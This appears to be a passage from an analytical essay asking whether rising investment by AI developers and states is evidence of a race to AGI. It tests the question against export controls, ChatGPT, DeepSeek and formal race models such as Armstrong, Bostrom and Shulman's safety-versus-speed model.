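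Now suppose that something outside the firms' control, such as an electricity shortage, limits B to half its planned spending in the third year.

| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm B, held back in year 3 | 10 | 15 | 11.25 | |
| Firm A, if it follows demand | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 33.75 |
| Firm A, if it follows B | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 16.9 |

If A follows demand, B's trouble doesn't change A's spending. If A follows B, it spends 1.5 times $11.25 billion, or about $16.9 billion, which is half of what it would otherwise have spent. If A gave equal weight to demand and to B, it would spend about $25.3 billion, so the size of the drop indicates how much weight A gives to B.

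The test works only if the shock hits one firm, the other notices, and nothing else changes. Even then, only a cut in A's spending after B's setback would be hard to explain without rivalry. If A maintains or increases its spending, the reason is less clear. For example, B's customers may have moved to A, or A may see a chance to make its lead permanent.

Theorists of races disagree about how firms respond when the one that is behind suffers a setback. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the follower always goes as fast as it can. The leader advances until its AI is a certain distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. A setback for the follower could therefore lengthen the leader's pause. In a patent race, by contrast, a setback may lead the follower to give up.

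### ChatGPT, the export controls and DeepSeek

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, every company could see that OpenAI was ahead and that millions of people wanted a chatbot. A company worried about rivals would have spent more, but so would one interested only in customers, so higher spending after the release does not by itself show a race.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that the largest American technology companies raised their capital expenditure to a higher level from 2023, and interprets this as the start of an infrastructure race. The differences between the companies in that first year do not fit this interpretation well. Google had the most to fear from ChatGPT, but only Microsoft, whose partner OpenAI was ahead, increased its spending sharply. Demand explains this difference better than fear does, because Microsoft had OpenAI's new users to serve. But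 companies had to wait for chips and buildings, so the 2023 figures do not rule out a race.

The inference that companies are racing depends on internal documents from Google and Meta, which record changes of plan, and hardly at all on investment. The release of ChatGPT provides almost no evidence about whether states are racing. China's Politburo called for attention to AGI five months after the release, but the American chip controls came before it, and no government is known to have changed its AI budget because of ChatGPT.

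The export controls of October 2022 are closer to the worked example because they held back only one side. If American companies had been setting their budgets by those of Chinese rivals, they should have slowed their spending. Instead, the four largest had about two and a half times as much capital expenditure in 2025 as in 2022. This is good evidence that they were not simply matching Chinese companies, but they could still have been racing one another, since the controls left all of them free to buy chips.

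Two things weaken the test. ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks after the export controls, so the boom that followed might have hidden any slowdown. The controls also had a loophole that let Nvidia sell slightly slower chips in China for another year.

Among states, the US government caused the shock itself, so its later decisions can't show how it reacts to an unexpected setback for China. China's hurried effort to build its own chip industry is more informative, but a country that loses an important supplier will usually look for a replacement even if it is not racing anyone. Germany did so in 2022, when it rushed to build terminals for liquefied gas after Russia cut its deliveries.

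DeepSeek's R1 was the opposite kind of shock, because a rival turned out to be stronger than expected and had spent less. If each firm copied the other's budget, as in the worked example, the big American companies would have cut their budgets. They kept spending, which counts against that simple rule. Their spending is consistent with both a race for the best model and a response to demand, since either was a reason to continue.

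DeepSeek is also a private company, so its success was not a move by the Chinese state. The US government halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China within months of R1's release, as one would expect if it felt threatened, but it later allowed them again, which one would not expect.

A very small version of the worked example occurred in October 2026. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Amazon and Google did not change their forecasts, and Meta raised the low end of its forecast range by $5 billion. This is a weak test because the cut was less than 3% of Microsoft's forecast, the companies reported their results within days of one another, and only two months of the year remained. A year-long delay at one company would be a much better test. OpenAI's two-week pause in training that August is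 a similarly weak test. Outsiders also could not have seen a response to it, because developers do not publish how much computing power they devote to research.

### What models of a race predict

Economists and philosophers have also started by assuming that there is a race, then worked out how the contestants would behave. They leave others to compare this predicted behavior with what companies do.

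In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. Each team has a randomly assigned ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so a less able team can win by choosing less safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

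Teams' abilities range from 0 to μ, so a high μ means that ability matters more than carelessness. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team does not mind who succeeds and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, so that se/μ = 1/n, or

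s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, each has less to lose from carelessness, because it would probably not have won anyway.

The next table uses their formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

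Knowing how capable the teams are makes a disaster more likely, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut back on safety, while a team that knows nothing has to plan for the average case. But when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

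Frontier developers are near the bottom row of the table. They publish test scores and sell access to their models, so each knows roughly how good the others' released models are, and the gaps between them are often a few months. The weaker safety promises of 2025 and 2026 are what one would expect from Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the teams in that model don't spend any money, so rising investment is not evidence for or against it.

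Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, did include spending. They treated the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research and only the winner gets the prize. A team's chance of winning is

p = ax/(b + x + y)

where x is its own investment, y is its rival's, a is the best chance its technology could ever give it, and b is the difficulty of the research. The prize is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs c. Each team wants the best possible chance of winning, provided that it does not expect to lose money.

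A team breaks even or better only while total investment, x + y, is no more than a/c − b, called the team's competition coefficient. Suppose the coefficients are 12 for one team and 10 for the other. The stronger team can invest 12. The weaker one could not break even once total investment passed 10, so it stays out. With many teams, only the strongest takes part, or several if they tie for strongest.

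If the strongest team wants the largest profit instead of the best chance of winning, it invests less, which may leave room for a weaker team. A consolation prize, such as a useful product that falls short of AGI, makes teams invest more. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that there would never be many serious contenders, and put the number in 2018 at about six. They noted that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. Six was a good estimate, but patents were a poor guide to which companies would become frontier developers, since OpenAI became one and IBM did not.

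*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

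A firm may join a race to build AGI even if it expects to end up worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 150, and otherwise earns the winner 100. Even a firm that was sure to win would expect to lose 25. But if its rival is building AGI, a firm can expect to lose 75 by staying out and only 50 by joining in with an equal chance of winning. Each would stay out if it were sure that the other would too.

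If this is right, heavy investment does not mean that investors expect AGI to turn out well. That weakens Sarma and colleagues' view that investment reflects informed bets by people risking their own money, because the bets may be informed and still be ones that everybody would prefer not to make. This would also explain why company leaders ask for common rules while they build more data centres. Nobody can say whether the industry has passed the critical size, because that depends on the chance of catastrophe and the value of winning, and estimates of both vary widely.

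Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much of developers' speed comes from competition. In the model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months if one rule set the share of computing power that all three could use for research.

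The comparison assumes a race instead of measuring one. Gan assumes that competing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then chooses the strength of the contest that would make them do so. To choose the resulting speed, the laboratories would have to value a month saved at 8.3% in Gan's units of risk. Impatience and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the risk account for 0.75%, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. The laboratories' goals in the model do not include payments from customers, so the model cannot attribute any of their speed to demand.

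Gan's model is more useful for predicting what happens when one company slows down. Its rivals slow down too, but by less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down if a firm can make a convincing commitment. The worked example shows the same kind of response, and researchers can look for it the next time a developer pauses. They may learn less from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits at all six companies but sets no limit on speed, and Gan expects it to have no effect on the pace.

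### How concentrated the spending is

Spending on AI is very concentrated, as Naudé and Dimitri's model would predict. This is true of both the cloud companies' data centres and the huge funding rounds that OpenAI and Anthropic have raised.

High fixed costs can also concentrate an industry in a few companies without a race. Airbus and Boeing make most of the world's large airliners because designing one costs billions of dollars, and their competition has no end point. A data centre for training frontier models also costs billions, so concentration is consistent with the race model but is only weak evidence for it.

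The number of competitors fits the idea of a race less well. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are all training large models in the United States, as are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. These companies are almost certainly not equally strong, and some started late. Investors backed Anthropic in 2021 and xAI in 2023, when both were well behind, and by the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI. Investors who thought only the first company to reach AGI would make money would have needed great confidence to back a latecomer. They more likely expected second or third place to be worth having. If so, the contest does not meet the condition that most of the prize goes to whoever is first.

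*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models AI releases as a contest between two equal developers, each of which would rather jump ahead or fall back than keep pace. In the model, the two never release in the same month. If releases are cheap, each follows its rival after one or two months, and the lead changes eight to twelve times a year. OpenAI and Anthropic do overtake each other often, but in February 2026 they released models within minutes of each other. The model leaves out competition for press coverage, which may explain the difference.

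### Testing the other explanations

Companies may be responding to the same technical opportunity rather than to each other. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months for a decade. If rivalry had set the pace, one might expect growth to have jumped when OpenAI was founded or after ChatGPT was released. The steady rate suggests a cause that was present throughout. However, Richardson's arms-race equations also produce steady exponential growth when two rivals respond strongly to each other.

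This explanation accounts less well for the timing of the data centre boom. The scaling results were public in 2020, but the four companies' spending did not take off until 2024, so although opportunity made the boom possible, something else must have started it.

Customer demand is an obvious possible explanation for the rising investment. In the first quarter of 2026 Amazon's cloud business grew by 28%, its fastest rate in more than three years, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI*. Google's cloud customers had signed contracts for more than $460 billion of future services, nearly twice as much as a quarter earlier. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reports that demand for AI computing exceeded supply at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, though analysts could not yet identify a clear return on the investment.

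But a race can itself create demand. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, spoke of "unprecedented internal and external demand" for AI computing. Internal demand includes requests from Google's own researchers, who want computing power to train better models than OpenAI's. External demand includes orders from AI developers that pay cloud companies with money those companies invested in them, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out. If OpenAI and Anthropic are racing, their orders still look like ordinary sales to the cloud companies.

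This explanation fits Meta least well, because Meta has no queue of cloud customers comparable to Amazon's and still planned to spend almost twice as much in 2026 as in 2025. Better AI may help Meta sell advertisements, but Zuckerberg justified the spending by citing the danger of falling behind.

Some of the parallel growth is due to higher prices. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to the rising cost of memory chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*, and Meta raised its forecast partly for the same reason. Microsoft's $25 billion alone equals about 8% of the increase the four companies planned for 2026. When budgets rise together because the companies are paying the same suppliers more, the increase isn't evidence of a race or of customer demand.

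Cheap capital explains the investment peak of 2021 much better than the later boom. Amazon's free cash flow for the year to March 2026 fell 95% to $1.2 billion, and the company then raised its spending forecast. A company building only because money was plentiful would have slowed down. Cheap capital is a better explanation for investment by start-ups, which depend on investors' enthusiasm.

Whether the boom is a bubble depends largely on how long the equipment lasts. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), for the investment to pay off, each year's revenue from AI must cover running costs, the cost of capital and that year's capital expenditure divided by the useful life of what it bought. The four companies expected to spend about $730 billion in 2026. To recover that, they would need about $122 billion a year if everything they bought lasted six years, or $243 billion a year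 if it lasted three, before running costs and the cost of capital.

Buildings last for decades, but Kshirsagar and Chen (2025), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, estimate that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years. Companies spread the cost of the chips over five or six years in their accounts. The consultancy Bain had estimated that by 2030 the industry's revenue would fall $800 billion a year short of what it needed to pay for its investment. Assuming shorter chip lives, Kshirsagar and Chen raise the shortfall to more than $1.5 trillion. But data centre owners keep older chips in use for less demanding work, so the estimate of one to three years may be too low.

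Such calculations show that companies may be spending too much, but they don't show why. A race is one possible reason. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, models the boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue, which leads firms to invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify. The paper compares this overinvestment with the canal and railway manias of the 19th century and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. Railway companies raced each other to build lines between the same cities, and their investors were also caught in a bubble, so evidence of a bubble in AI is not evidence against a race.

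Demand is probably the largest single cause of the growth in spending at Amazon and Microsoft. It explains less convincingly why companies build capacity before they know what it will earn, and why Meta is one of them.

### The case that investment does reveal a race

The best reply to these doubts is that haste in spending has fewer possible causes than growth does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases this argument on the theory of real options, which economists use to analyze when to invest. If an investment is hard to undo and its return is very uncertain, a firm usually gains by waiting, because it will know more later and can still invest then. In AI, the United States and China have sped up their investment while the uncertainty remained large. They must therefore have something to lose by waiting, most likely because a rival could reach AGI first.

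The short life of chips strengthens the argument, because a company that waited a year could buy chips that do more work per dollar, and so has an unusually good reason to wait. A shared risk of catastrophe makes no difference if the danger is the same whoever builds AGI, since a company can't protect itself by holding back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument.

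Cloud companies that wait to invest also lose customers, because those who want computing power today will buy it elsewhere. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* calls the cloud companies' spending partly defensive for this reason. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* describes Microsoft, Amazon and Google as a "ruthless oligopoly" with a $250 billion cloud market to defend, in which none can risk waiting to see how AI develops. Sequoia knows the industry well as an investor in AI companies, and its account fits what Zuckerberg and Pichai told their shareholders.

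The haste is good evidence that the companies respond to one another, a part of Richardson's model that growth alone could not establish. It is weaker evidence of a race to AGI, because the companies may be hurrying to defend their shares of the cloud computing market. That market has supported three large and profitable competitors for years, and each can defend its share without reaching AGI first.

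Sacrifices that customers did not ask for would be stronger evidence of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites AI laboratories that closed their safety teams. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise, but reportedly did not deliver it. OpenAI may have lost faith in the team's approach or fallen out with the team's leaders, but a company under less time pressure could have spared the computing power more easily.

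*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents such closures as evidence of a race between the United States and China. This does not follow, because Microsoft's board and OpenAI's managers decide how much to spend and which teams to keep, and they had American competitors to worry about. Adding up company investment by country gives national totals that no government chose. The argument from haste applies to a state only when the state itself commits money that it cannot easily get back. China's chip programme comes closest, since it is expensive, hard to reverse and uncertain to succeed, but China stood to lose its supply of chips by waiting, which is a different risk from losing a race to AGI.
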